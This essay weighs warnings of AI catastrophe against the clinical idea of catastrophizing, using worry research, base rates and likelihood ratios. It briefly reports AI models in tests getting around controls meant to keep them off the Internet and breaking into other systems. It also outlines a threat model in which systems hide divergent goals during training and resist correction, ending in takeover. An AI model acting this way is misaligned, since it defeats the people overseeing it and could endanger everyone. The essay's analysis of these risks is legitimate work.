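# Telling warranted concern about AI catastrophe from catastrophizing

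## What is catastrophizing, and when is concern about a catastrophe warranted?

Catastrophizing is the habit of overestimating how likely or how bad the worst outcome is, usually by moving from one "what if" to the next. Psychotherapists brought the word into use for a pattern they saw in patients. In the autumn of 2026, critics made much the same charge against AI researchers who warned that the technology could kill or overpower humanity. Concern about a catastrophe is warranted when its strength matches the probability and severity that the evidence supports. Warranted concern and catastrophizing look alike from the outside because both lead people to talk about the worst case.

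### The warnings of 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent about three years there and at its rival OpenAI, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. According to Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, he spoke out partly because of a breach in July, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls that kept them off the Internet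 and broke into systems of the AI start-up Hugging Face.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match what people want.) He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He was referring to future systems; Maxwell (2026) noted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that he judged current risks low.

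Hubinger's number is less unusual than it sounds. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called it "not unreasonable" in a television interview. Ball recounts the interview with some dismay in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers that asked about a broader event, human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Over half gave it at least a 10% chance.

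In November Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, went further. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the three-year chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells's account of the first lecture in *Driverless* (2026). A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he said that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

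Hubinger's figure is for the death of everyone, while Christiano's figures are for a loss of control, after which he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Critics answered that people worried about the risk had frightened themselves. One critic, Hamiel (2026, *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*), blamed closed circles and science fiction for exaggerating tiny probabilities.

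### Two ways to overrate a catastrophe

The clinical use of "catastrophizing" is older and narrower than its use as an insult. Pike, Serfaty and Robinson (2021), in *The development and psychometric properties of a self-report Catastrophizing Questionnaire*, trace the term to Albert Ellis, one of the founders of cognitive therapy. Ellis used it for people who see any bad outcome as catastrophic and intolerable, even though the outcome is likely to be less bad than they expect. Aaron Beck, the other founder, wrote of "magnification", the habit of exaggerating the size of one's problems. In 1979 he refined this to mean always thinking of the worst and expecting it to happen to oneself.

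Pike and colleagues use these definitions to separate two errors that often occur together. People can overestimate how likely a bad event is, or how severe it would be. Someone who thinks a social rejection would be a catastrophe overestimates its severity, though the rejection may well come. A patient with panic disorder who mistakes a pounding heart for the start of a heart attack overestimates the probability, but is right about the severity, because heart attacks do kill people.

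*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and an existential risk as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Human extinction is at the extreme end of that scale, so its severity is hard to exaggerate, and hardly anyone disputes it. There is more room to exaggerate the severity of an AI takeover that people survive. Christiano regards even that as the end of human self-determination, while Hamiel remarks that being disempowered is quite different from being dead. The dispute over Coxon and Hubinger, however, is about likelihood.

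Pike and colleagues also give the everyday definition of catastrophizing, "imagining or predicting the worst possible outcome", but by that definition a doctor who correctly tells a patient that a disease is fatal would be catastrophizing. The error has to be overrating the danger, which can only be judged against a better estimate. Doctors have such an estimate for a pounding heart because they have seen a great many of them. A critic who calls Hubinger's 10% catastrophizing needs reasons to think the evidence supports a much lower figure, and those reasons will be about AI. Once the critic has given them, the word "catastrophizing" doesn't help show that Hubinger is wrong and only adds a guess about how he went wrong.

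### Warranted at the time

Waiting to see whether a feared event happens is a poor way to judge whether the fear was justified. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a dangerous clot and orders a scan, which comes back clear. The concern was still warranted, and if the doctor's estimates are good, nine in ten such concerns will end this way. Now suppose a man refuses to board a plane because of a dream, and the plane crashes. The crash doesn't make his fear justified, because the dream gave him no evidence that it would happen.

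Whether a concern is warranted therefore depends on the evidence a person had, or could reasonably have obtained, when they formed it, so the same fear can be warranted in one year and excessive in another. Christiano told his Toronto audience that the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming, and on the podcast he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Whether or not he interpreted these developments correctly, people making the extinction argument in 2014 could not have cited them.

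A person's level of concern should match the risk that the evidence supports. A 10% chance of everyone's death would justify a great deal of concern and expense, but it would not justify telling people that they are going to die. Low concern has to meet the same standard. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun says he has "zero concerns" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), and that position needs evidence that the risk is low enough to ignore.

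### True, sound, anxious

Disputes over whether concern about AI catastrophe is warranted mix up three questions: whether the conclusion is true, whether the evidence and reasoning support the probability given in the conclusion, and whether the person making the argument is anxious.

The usual argument behind warnings about AI is that companies are building increasingly capable systems that pursue goals over many steps. Developers train these systems to score well rather than writing their goals by hand, and a system can learn to score well without acquiring the aims its developers intended. Grey and Segerie describe two ways this can go wrong: a system may follow an instruction literally but defeat its purpose, or it may behave well in training and follow other priorities once it is capable enough. More intelligence does not fix this. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a speech in which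 Hinton said that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things. A system whose goals differ from ours has a reason to avoid correction, which would stop it from reaching them. If it is also much more capable than the people overseeing it, they may be unable to stop it. Humans would then have lost control, and their survival would depend on a system that does not share their aims.

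Each step in that argument is a claim about machines and how people train them, so a reader can doubt any step without knowing the writer's mood.

The three answers can differ. If the argument fails at some step, the probability of catastrophe returns to what it was without the argument, which need not be zero. Marcus (2026) separates belief from truth in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, where he accepts Coxon's testimony that people inside the companies sincerely fear extinction but thinks they are mistaken.

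*AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reports that therapists are seeing more clients who are anxious about AI. One therapist in Silicon Valley said such fears had become a regular part of her workday, including among clients outside the technology industry. This does not show whether the danger is real, because an imaginary danger could make people just as anxious. It also does not show that these clients are catastrophizing, since a very anxious person can still judge the probabilities correctly. Pike and colleagues ran five online studies with 734 participants in total and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. They found that catastrophizing was distinct from both anxiety and worry, though it was more common among people with anxiety or depression.

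### What a marker is worth

A marker is an observable feature of an argument or its author that people take as a sign of catastrophizing, such as a long chain of "ifs" or a vivid story about the catastrophe. Three ideas from probability are enough to work out how much a marker should count.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Christiano's coin flip is an example, since it is the chance of a takeover given that development continues at full speed. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, attaches a similar condition to his estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. An overall forecast weights each case by its probability. With invented numbers, if full speed has a 60% chance and carries a 50% risk of takeover, and a slowdown has a 40% chance and carries a 20% risk, the overall risk is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or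 38%. Quoting the coin flip without its condition makes the forecast more alarming than it was.

A *base rate* is how often something happens in a set of comparable cases. If 1,000 people come to a clinic afraid that they are having a heart attack, and 20 of them are, the base rate is 2%. Suppose 80% of the heart-attack patients have a certain symptom, but only 10% of the others do. Then the symptom appears in 16 patients with heart attacks and 98 without, so a patient with the symptom has a 16 in 114 chance of a heart attack, or about 14%. The symptom's *likelihood ratio* is how often it appears when the hypothesis is true divided by how often it appears when the hypothesis is false. Here it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. A ratio of 8 is strong evidence, but the patient is still probably not having a heart attack, because the base rate is so low. In a clinic where half the patients were having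 heart attacks, a patient with the same symptom would have an 89% chance of having one.

The recent break-ins by AI agents show why the denominator of that ratio matters. Hall reports that Coxon and Hubinger see them as early signs of a catastrophe, while Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits says that they have generally been security incidents. A break-in raises the probability of an eventual loss of control only to the extent that it is more likely in a world heading toward one than in a world with careless test setups and ordinary bugs. In July, Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its models mostly to operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

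Likelihood ratios also explain why waiting to see would teach so little about Hubinger's estimate. Set his 10% against a skeptic's 0.1%, and start out undecided between them. If humanity is still here in ten years, the skeptic had given that a 99.9% chance and Hubinger 90%. Survival alone would lower the probability that Hubinger had the better number from 50% to about 47%. (What AI systems do in the meantime could tell us far more.)

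A marker can be common in unsound arguments and still be weak evidence that an argument is unsound. Suppose it appears in 80% of unsound arguments and 60% of sound ones. Among 100 arguments of each kind, 140 have the marker, and 80 of those are unsound. Finding the marker therefore raises the probability that an argument is unsound from 50% to 57%. If only one argument in five was unsound to begin with, the probability rises from 20% to 25%.

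The marker's absence would be slightly better evidence than its presence. Of the 60 arguments without it, 20 are unsound, so its absence lowers the probability that an argument is unsound from 50% to 33%. If only 10% of sound arguments had the marker, finding it would raise that probability from 50% to 89%. Some supposed markers have a ratio of exactly 1, so they can't help tell sound arguments from unsound ones. For example, talk of everyone dying appears in every argument for a risk of extinction, whether or not the argument is sound.

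Combining weak markers helps less than it seems to. Three independent markers, each as weak as the one in the 80-and-60 example, would raise a 50% guess to 70%. But markers are seldom independent. A writer who tells a vivid story about the end of the world will often tell a long one too, so a critic who counts vividness and length separately is partly counting the same evidence twice.

The same applies to signs of complacency, such as scorn for people who worry. To judge whether a feature is a sign of either error, we need to know what percentage of cases have it when people make the error and what percentage have it when they don't. People tend not to collect the second percentage. For example, a list of failed doomsday prophecies can show how common a feature is among bad warnings. To learn how common it is among good ones, someone has to review warnings that were sound when people made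 them, including those about harms that never arrived.

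## What do clinical studies find when people catastrophize?

Since the early 1990s, clinical psychologists have compared people who worry for much of the day with people who seldom worry. Most of these studies use the catastrophizing interview, which gives people every opportunity for *anxious elaboration*, which means adding feared consequences to a line of thought without evidence that makes them more likely. Vasey and Borkovec (1992), in *A catastrophizing assessment of worrisome thoughts*, modeled the interview on decatastrophizing, a technique therapists use to help patients question their worst fears.

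### How the interview works

Osleger (2012) describes the catastrophizing interview in *Can the catastrophizing interview technique be used to develop understanding*. The participant spends two minutes listing current worries. The interviewer picks the one that has preoccupied the participant most over the past week and asks what worries them about it. The interviewer then asks what about that answer they would find "fearful or bad if it did actually happen", and repeats this question with each new answer until the participant can't think of another, refuses to go on, or gives the same general answer three times.

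In an invented example, an interviewer asks a student why she is worried about an exam, and she says she might fail it. The interviewer asks what would be bad about failing, and she says she would have to leave her course. Asked what would be bad about that, she says she wouldn't find a decent job, then that she couldn't pay her rent, and then that she would have to move back in with her parents. Each answer counts as one step. Participants rate their discomfort as they go and also rate how likely the events in the chain are.

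Because of the words "if it did actually happen", the student never has to defend the claim that she will fail. She supposes it and says what would follow, then supposes that too. The interview measures how far people carry this chain and how they feel as they do, not how the probabilities combine along it.

### What chronic worriers did differently

Vasey and Borkovec interviewed undergraduates who said they worried at least half the day and others who said they worried a tenth of it or less. According to Osleger, the worriers' chains of worries averaged 14.2 steps and the nonworriers' averaged 9.1. The worriers became more uncomfortable as the chain went on, while the nonworriers' discomfort did not change. The worriers also thought the events in their chains were more likely to happen.

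Worriers' chains tended to be longer, but the two groups feared mostly the same things. Pike and colleagues describe the study as showing that worriers' steps were more catastrophic, but Vasey and Borkovec themselves report that, with few exceptions, the content of the chains did not differ.

Even length is a modest clue, because the two groups overlapped a good deal. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, was about 10 steps for worriers and 6 for nonworriers. If both sets of counts followed a bell curve, which is only roughly right, a randomly chosen worrier would produce more steps than a randomly chosen nonworrier about two times in three. Under the same assumption, about 59% of worriers and 31% of nonworriers would go beyond 12 steps. Going beyond 12 steps is therefore evidence that someone is a worrier, with a likelihood ratio of just under 2, but not evidence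 that the exam will go badly.

### Worrying as the Statue of Liberty

Vasey and Borkovec suggested that worriers catastrophize for longer than other people because they have asked "what if?" about the same topics many times and already have answers. If that were the whole explanation, worriers should not continue longer than other people on a topic that nobody has ever worried about.

Davey and Levy tested this in six studies, published in 1998 as *Catastrophic worrying*. In one, participants imagined the worries they would have if they were the Statue of Liberty, and worriers still produced more steps than non-worriers. They also produced more when the interview began from a part of their life they felt good about.

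Davey and Levy then reversed the interview, asking what would be *good* about each step. Worriers again went on longer than nonworriers when the topic was new, but not when they had to find good consequences of their own real worry. Osleger's explanation is that their negative associations with the worry interfered.

It seems that worriers tend to persist at any task made of repeated questions, whether the answers are gloomy or cheerful. Old worries still play some part. Worriers were more likely than nonworriers to say that the steps in a new worry contained information relevant to their existing worries.

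Worriers also tended to describe their worries in terms of their own failings, whatever the topic. A worrier playing the statue might end up fearing that she had let the whole city down. *The Perseverative Worry Bout* (Davey and Meeten, 2016), a review of this research, reports that statements about being inadequate or unable to cope become more common as a bout of worry continues. But Osleger calls the results of the two studies on this point somewhat inconsistent, which weakens the evidence.

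Hazlett-Stevens and Craske (2003) later varied the design by giving everyone the same topics, so that differences in what people chose to worry about could not explain the results. They compared non-anxious college students with students whose answers resembled those of people with generalized anxiety disorder, which mainly involves excessive and uncontrollable worry about many things. According to Osleger, the anxious students produced more steps and felt more distress. They were also in a worse mood throughout, which the researchers did not adjust for.

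Provencher, Freeston, Dugas and Ladouceur (2000) found, as the original study did, that high worriers rated their outcomes as more likely than low worriers rated theirs. They also found that high worriers reached more serious outcomes, which the original study did not find. High worriers gave more steps too, but the difference was not statistically significant, which may only be because a sample of 20 people was too small to detect it.

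### Why worriers keep going

A negative mood alone can make people catastrophize in more steps. Johnston and Davey (1997) showed people negative, neutral or positive television news and then interviewed them. The groups had not differed beforehand in mood or in how much they tended to worry, but those who saw the negative news felt worse afterward and produced more steps.

One possible reason is that a bad mood brings bad memories to mind, which then supply answers to "what if?". Startup and Davey tested this in *Mood-as-input and catastrophic worrying* (2001) by inducing negative, neutral or positive moods in volunteers. Those in a negative mood gave the most steps in the catastrophizing interview, but they also gave the most when listing what was *good* about a situation, a task that bad memories would not help with.

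Startup and Davey favor another explanation, the *mood-as-input* account, in which people use their mood as evidence about whether they have finished a task. Their conclusion depends on their *stop rule*, the test they use to decide when to quit.

Under an "as many as can" rule, a person keeps going until they have considered everything. *Goal Directed Worry Rules Are Associated with Distinct Patterns* gives an example from a checklist of such rules: "I must keep worrying about this, otherwise things won't get done properly". Under a "feel like continuing" rule, a person keeps going only for as long as they want to. In a bad mood, the person using the first rule continues because they take feeling bad as a sign that the job is unfinished, while the person using the second stops because they take it as a sign that they have had enough. In a good mood, the first person stops because they feel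 satisfied that the work is done, while the second is happy to continue.

The experiments fit this pattern fairly well. Startup and Davey told worriers and nonworriers which rule to use. Worriers produced significantly more steps than nonworriers with the "as many as can" rule, but slightly fewer with the "feel like continuing" rule. Since worriers' persistence depends on the instructions, their long chains in the Statue of Liberty study probably owe a good deal to the rule they normally use.

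A sense of responsibility may explain why they bring such a demanding rule. Startup and Davey, in *Inflated responsibility and the use of stop rules for catastrophic worrying*, found that high worriers began the task feeling more responsible than low worriers for considering every issue fully. The researchers then raised or lowered people's sense of responsibility. More responsibility lengthened the chains of people in a bad mood and shortened those of people in a good one, as the account predicts if responsibility makes people adopt the stricter rule. However, they did not check which rules people were using.

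Many worriers also believe that worrying is useful. Davey and Meeten cite a study in which people with generalized anxiety disorder said that worrying prevents bad events or prepares them for the worst. Someone who believes this has a reason to keep worrying. Low confidence has a similar effect. Davey, Jubb and Cameron (1996) lowered some people's confidence in their ability to solve problems and raised other people's. The group with lowered confidence gave more catastrophizing steps.

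People may use their mood to judge whether they have thought enough about a danger. Davey and Meeten point out that people rely on mood when they lack the expertise to judge a question directly, or when the question is complicated. Questions about the future often meet both conditions, and worrying about them has no natural end, since one can always ask "what if?" again.

Yet bouts of worry do end. In 2007 Davey, Eldridge and colleagues found that worriers' moods tended to get worse during the interview. In a second experiment, participants had moved away from the "as many as can" rule by the time they finished. Davey and Meeten think this switch is one way out of worry, because once people start asking whether they feel like continuing, a bad mood gives them a reason to stop. If so, the chain ends when the worrier is fed up, and its last step need not be the outcome they have most reason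 to expect.

### How threats get into the chain

Mood-as-input explains why a worrier continues. *A cognitive model of pathological worry* (Hirsch and Mathews, 2012) explains why the threat came to mind. In this model, whatever a person is trying to think about competes for attention with any threat they have noticed or remembered. The threat competes more strongly if the person habitually pays attention to signs of danger or interprets ambiguous information as dangerous. Deliberately controlling attention counteracts this.

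In most people that control is enough to keep minor threats out of mind. In chronic worriers the habits are stronger, and the control is often weaker. Once a threatening thought comes to mind, the worrier treats it as a problem to solve and starts asking "what if?". Answering those questions takes up the attention the worrier needs to stop thinking about the threat.

Some of the evidence that anxious people tend to interpret ambiguous things as threatening comes from word tests. In one, people saw the word "growth" and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a real word. Compared with other people, anxious people were faster to recognize "cancer" than "plant". In another, people with generalized anxiety disorder heard words that could be spelled two ways, and they wrote "die" more often than "dye".

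Such differences appear mainly when the threat is moderate or unclear. Hirsch and Mathews note that a severe enough threat captures nearly everyone's attention. Noticing a danger quickly is therefore better evidence that someone is a worrier when the danger is doubtful than when it is obvious.

Training experiments suggest that these habits help cause worry and don't just result from it. Davey and Meeten describe one in which researchers trained half of a group of high worriers to direct their attention to harmless material. Afterward, these people had fewer negative intrusive thoughts than the other half, but the thoughts they did have were just as negative. A similar experiment on interpretation had the same result. This agrees with Vasey and Borkovec's finding that worriers differ from other people more in how many fears they produce than in what they fear.

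The two accounts fit together because a habit of noticing threats gives the worrier new things to worry about, and a strict stop rule combined with a bad mood keeps the worrier working through them. Davey and Meeten combine the accounts in a single model but acknowledge gaps. For instance, nobody had yet shown that noticing a threat triggers the strict stop rule.

Hirsch and Mathews also describe worry as mostly verbal and rather abstract, as in "What if something terrible happens?". Stöber, Tepperwien and Staak (2000) asked people to elaborate on their worries and rated how concrete the answers were. Osleger reports that more worry was associated with vaguer answers, even though many worriers believe that worrying helps them solve problems. The study was correlational, so it can't show whether worry makes people vague or vagueness keeps them worrying.

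### How often the worries come true

Worriers gave their feared events higher probabilities than nonworriers did, but the interview studies did not measure whose estimates were more accurate, so the nonworriers could in theory have been underestimating the risk.

Hengen and Alpers (2019), in *What's the Risk?*, surveyed 630 people online about spiders, snakes and everyday fears. More fearful people did not think they were more likely to come across the thing they feared, but they expected worse to happen if they did. That is the kind of step examined in the catastrophizing interview. The study compared fearful people with less fearful ones, not with records of how often spiders bite, so it doesn't show whose expectations were more accurate. Earlier studies had given mixed results. In one small study, anxious patients were no worse at judging risks than other people, and both groups overestimated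 rare risks.

In *Exposing Worry's Deceit*, LaFreniere and Newman (2020) compared the worries of 29 people in treatment for generalized anxiety disorder with what actually happened. For ten days, participants recorded their worries when prompted and reviewed them online each night. They then noted over 30 days whether the feared outcomes occurred, and independent raters coded the records. Of the predictions, 91.4% did not come true. The most common result for an individual participant was that none did.

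That percentage alone doesn't show that the worries were excessive, because a participant who had given each feared outcome a 9% chance would have been about right. But the participants expected the outcomes much more often than they happened. This is better evidence of catastrophizing than a high step count, because it compares the stated probability with a known result.

The sample was small, though, and everyone in it had the disorder, so the study gives no figure for people who worry less. It also covered only worries about personal matters that would be resolved within a month, so it could not test fears about events ten years away. And some of the feared events may not have happened because the worry led someone to prevent them, as when fear of missing a deadline makes a person start work.

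Keeping the record seemed to help the participants. Those with a higher percentage of untrue worries improved more, which fits the idea that they had not been learning from their false alarms. *Approaching Cognitive Behavior Therapy For Generalized Anxiety Disorder* gives the example of someone who worries every day about being late for work and never registers that they always arrive on time. In the treatment it describes, clients write down each worry with a specific feared outcome, pictured as a film director might set up the scene. After the event, they rate whether it went better or worse than expected. Therapists ask for something concrete partly because an abstract dread is hard to check.

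### Problems with the interview

Pike and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the catastrophizing interview. The interviewer knows which participants have a diagnosis and could unintentionally press those participants harder. Researchers have no objective standard for deciding how catastrophic a step is. Because the interviewer keeps asking for another step, participants may supply more than they would have thought of on their own.

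The last problem is serious because the questions themselves can produce a long chain. *The interaction of affective with psychotic processes* describes an experiment in which researchers used the same procedure to make patients with persecutory delusions worry. They led each patient to at least ten steps on each of two worries, more than the average nonworrier gave in Vasey and Borkovec's study. Giving ten answers because someone keeps asking "and then what?" does not show a habit of catastrophizing.

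The number of steps also depends partly on people's verbal ability. When Osleger gave the interview to 88 children aged 9 to 11, the number of steps was related to their tendency to worry only after she controlled for factors such as verbal ability. The children who worried more were also more likely to give extreme or circular answers.

Even among adults, the number of steps doesn't always rise with worry. In a sample of 30 people, Davey and others (2005) found no significant correlation between the number of steps and a general tendency to worry, although both were related to the "as many as can" rule. Most of the interview studies recruited students or other non-clinical volunteers, so their results may not hold for patients. Answering an interviewer aloud also differs from worrying while lying awake at night.

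### The markers that the studies support

Each marker below describes either an argument's content or the thinking process behind it. A reader of the finished argument can see the content but usually has to guess at the process.

| Marker | Kind | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Adding more feared consequences than other people do, even on unfamiliar or pleasant topics | Process | Most of the interview studies, though the groups overlap |
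| Becoming more distressed as the chain grows | Process | The original study and a later one with set topics |
| Feeling bound to cover every possibility, and taking a bad mood as a sign that some remain | Process | Several experiments, mostly with volunteers |
| Noticing threats quickly and interpreting unclear information as threatening | Process | Word tests and training experiments |
| Failing to register that past fears came to nothing | Process | Clinical observation; the study of untrue worries fits it |
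| Giving feared events too high a probability | Content | Two interview studies against other people's ratings, and one small study against real outcomes |
| Ending at a more serious outcome | Content | Disputed: one study of 20 people for it, the original study mostly against |
| Describing the feared outcome in abstract terms | Content | Correlational |
| Bringing personal inadequacy into unrelated topics | Content | Somewhat inconsistent |

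## Can the clinical signs tell a false alarm from a true one?

The clinical signs mostly can't tell a false alarm from a true one unless someone already knows how dangerous the feared thing is. Two women waiting for biopsy results might both lie awake going from one "what if" to the next, feeling worse with each step, though only one has cancer. A psychologist who interviewed them could learn a lot about how each of them worries, but the interviews wouldn't show which one has cancer.

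A therapist can call a fear of a pounding heart excessive because doctors know how dangerous a pounding heart usually is. Nobody knows the risk of AI catastrophe that well, and Hubinger and LeCun disagree about how large it is.

### Treating a fear that may be correct

Patients facing serious illness or loss often object that their thoughts aren't distorted, because things really are that bad. *Three ways to change your mind* (Moorey, 2023) suggests how a therapist can proceed. It sorts the techniques of cognitive behavior therapy (CBT) by what the therapist asks about a belief.

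Moorey encourages therapists to switch between three epistemic styles, or ways of deciding what to believe. A *rational-empiricist* therapist asks whether the belief is true, and may have the patient "take the thought to court" by listing the evidence for and against it. A *pragmatist* asks whether holding the belief helps. A *constructivist* asks whether there is another way to see the situation, and may ask patients to imagine what they would tell a friend in the same position.

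Moorey recommends testing a thought against reality when it is both unrealistic and unhelpful. When it is realistic but unhelpful, he recommends asking what good it does. He borrows an example from Aaron Beck, a tightrope walker who thinks "If I fall I will die". The thought is correct but unhelpful to dwell on halfway across. Beliefs can also be unrealistic but helpful. Someone with multiple sclerosis may get up every morning because they hope for a cure, and Moorey would weigh the hope's benefit to the patient against its harm to the family, without pressing the patient about the odds.

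To use this scheme, a therapist has to already know whether the thought is realistic. Everyone at the circus knows what a fall would do, but to classify a patient's expectation that AI will kill everyone, the therapist would first have to settle the dispute between Hubinger and LeCun.

Therapists can partly get around this. Moorey notes that in health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, the feared event often lies in the distant future, so no experiment can disprove it now. The therapist instead tests whether checking and seeking reassurance make the patient any less preoccupied. Someone who reads AI news until two in the morning could run the same test and find that the reading leaves them more anxious and no better informed. The result would be the same whether the risk of catastrophe was 0.1% or 30%.

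In *How CBT Therapists Help Clients with Real Life Problems*, an October 2025 article for the Beck Institute, Judith Beck, Aaron Beck's daughter, described two people whose terrible thoughts were accurate. Ashley had lost her house in a hurricane, Mark had lost his in a fire, and both said "We've lost everything". Ashley then asked what she could do, and a shelter volunteer helped her go through her options until she decided to call her aunt. She was upset, but in Beck's view she didn't need psychotherapy. Mark became depressed. He told himself that he was failing his family and that they wouldn't survive, and he kept making dire predictions even after he recognized that this wasn't helping him.

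Beck did ask Mark for the evidence behind his thoughts, but she also asked how he could cope now that the worst had happened, and what constantly thinking about the worst was doing to him. Mark believed that worrying helped him plan ways to avoid disaster. When they looked at what it had produced, they found constant anxiety and no solutions. Beck then tested whether he had any control over the habit by having him worry as hard as he could for a couple of minutes and then turn his attention to his breathing. He said he felt calmer.

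Ashley and Mark both had the thought about losing everything. They differed in what they did with it, and we can't infer much from that about how much either of them had lost.

Therapists who work with cancer patients also warn against the opposite mistake, false reassurance. *Acute cancer cognitive therapy* (2014) argues that many thoughts a therapist might call distorted, such as "cancer means death", contain a "grain of truth". It also describes a "tyranny of positive thinking", in which people tell patients to stay positive and refuse to discuss the possibility of death, leaving patients to face it alone. A therapist who assured every frightened patient that nothing would happen would also be misjudging the probability.

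Patients can therefore do well in this kind of therapy without changing their estimate of the danger. If a person who fears AI starts sleeping again, that improvement is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. These questioning techniques are also popular, but Moorey says the evidence for them as treatment is very limited.

### What climate worriers are like

People who worry about climate change have also been called hysterical. In *My Worries Are Rational, Climate Change Is Not*, Verplanken and Roy (2013) set out to refute the charge by testing whether such people tend to be pathological worriers. In the summer of 2012, 132 people completed their online survey. Most were university students in Europe, and the average age was 26. The main comparison excluded the 12 who never had upsetting thoughts about the environment, leaving 120.

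These 120 people listed their worries, 660 in all, and then rated how habitual their worrying was on a 12-item scale. One item described worrying as something "I find hard not to do". They also filled in the Penn State Worry Questionnaire, a standard measure of pathological worry that psychologists use to pick out people with generalized anxiety disorder. It includes statements such as "My worries overwhelm me".

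The correlation between habitual ecological worry and pathological worry was −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to +0.13). Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a value this close to 0 means that one score gives almost no help in predicting the other. The study was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5, the usual range between measures of habitual negative thinking and psychological symptoms. The habitual worriers did have greener attitudes (a correlation of 0.47) and reported greener behavior (0.37).

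Habitual worry about the environment was therefore almost useless as a marker of pathological worry in this sample. Verplanken and Roy go further and describe habitual ecological worriers as "lacking in any psychopathology", but a correlation near zero can't show that. It means only that pathological worry was about as common among the strongly habitual worriers as among the others, and some people in both groups may have had it. Verplanken and Roy also acknowledge that they relied on students and measured no disorders unrelated to anxiety.

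They call ecological worry an adaptive response to "a serious problem", but the evidence that the problem is serious comes from climate science, not from the questionnaires. If the same 120 people had worried just as habitually about an invasion from Mars, the correlation with pathological worry might have been equally low.

Later research was less reassuring about the effects of worry. Saalwirth (2026), in *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness*, summarizes several studies that found drawbacks. One linked climate worry to more negative feelings and slightly lower life satisfaction. Another followed adolescents over time and found higher rates of depression among those whose worry stayed high. In a third, climate concern predicted a small increase in distress but was unrelated to life satisfaction.

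Saalwirth suspected that hopelessness, which means expecting a bad outcome and believing that nobody can do anything about it, mattered more than worry. She surveyed 339 adults in Germany and then another 313. In the first survey, people who were more hopeless about the climate had lower emotional wellbeing (a correlation of −0.30) and lower life satisfaction (−0.23). Worry had essentially no relationship with either (0.00 and 0.07). Worry correlated with climate-friendly behavior (0.65), while hopelessness did not (0.02). The second survey showed the same pattern.

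Both surveys recruited people through mailing lists and social media and measured them only once, so they can't show whether hopelessness lowers wellbeing or unhappy people become hopeless. Still, they give a reason to distinguish worry from despair when judging how people respond to AI. An estimate like Hubinger's leaves most of the probability on survival, so it gives people a reason to act, which certainty that everyone will die does not. But neither Saalwirth's worry scale nor her hopelessness scale measures whether people are mistaken. A patient with an incurable disease, for example, can be hopeless about recovery without being mistaken.

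The climate results may also not fully apply to AI. Saalwirth cites older research in which people who worried about themselves and those close to them had poorer wellbeing, while worry about society did little or no harm. Human extinction would affect both a person's family and society, so it is hard to guess which pattern fear of it would follow.

### AI anxiety as a clinical idea

*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, divides AI anxiety into five kinds, ranging from worry about keeping up with the technology to "existential and catastrophic" anxiety about human survival. Jo regards AI anxiety as a reaction to stress that can make existing problems worse, not as a separate disorder.

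In the review, Jo tells clinicians to separate valid concerns from anxiety rooted in psychopathology by judging whether the fear reflects realistic risks or has become "disproportionate to the actual threat". Jo gives them plenty of help with assessing the patient but no method of establishing what the actual threat is. To assess the patient, they can ask whether the patient avoids AI at work, check whether beliefs about it have become fixed, find out how far sleep and relationships have suffered, and measure anxiety and depression with standard questionnaires.

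A clinician can check whether some fears are warranted. If a patient is afraid of losing a particular job to AI, the clinician can start by looking at the employer's plans and the state of the industry. The risk of extinction is harder to check, because experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

Some of the treatment advice still assumes the alarm is false. Jo recommends psychoeducation (teaching patients about their condition) to help them see AI as one of many tools they can understand and manage, not as an uncontrollable threat. But Christiano and his critics disagree about whether people will be able to keep managing AI. Jo's example of a healthier thought is that AI may automate some tasks, but the patient's judgment, relationships and ethical responsibility remain crucial. This is also a forecast, and it could be too optimistic for some jobs.

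Jo also suggests gradual exposure, in which patients start with easy uses of AI, such as summarizing a document, and compare what they feared with what happened. This seems sensible for treating fear of using a chatbot. But the summary would probably turn out fine whether or not AI will eventually take over, so a patient who fears extinction would learn almost nothing about that risk.

The review lists warnings from prominent experts among the things that can strengthen catastrophic fears, but these warnings are also evidence. A patient who became more worried after hearing Hinton may have responded sensibly to the opinion of someone who knows the field.

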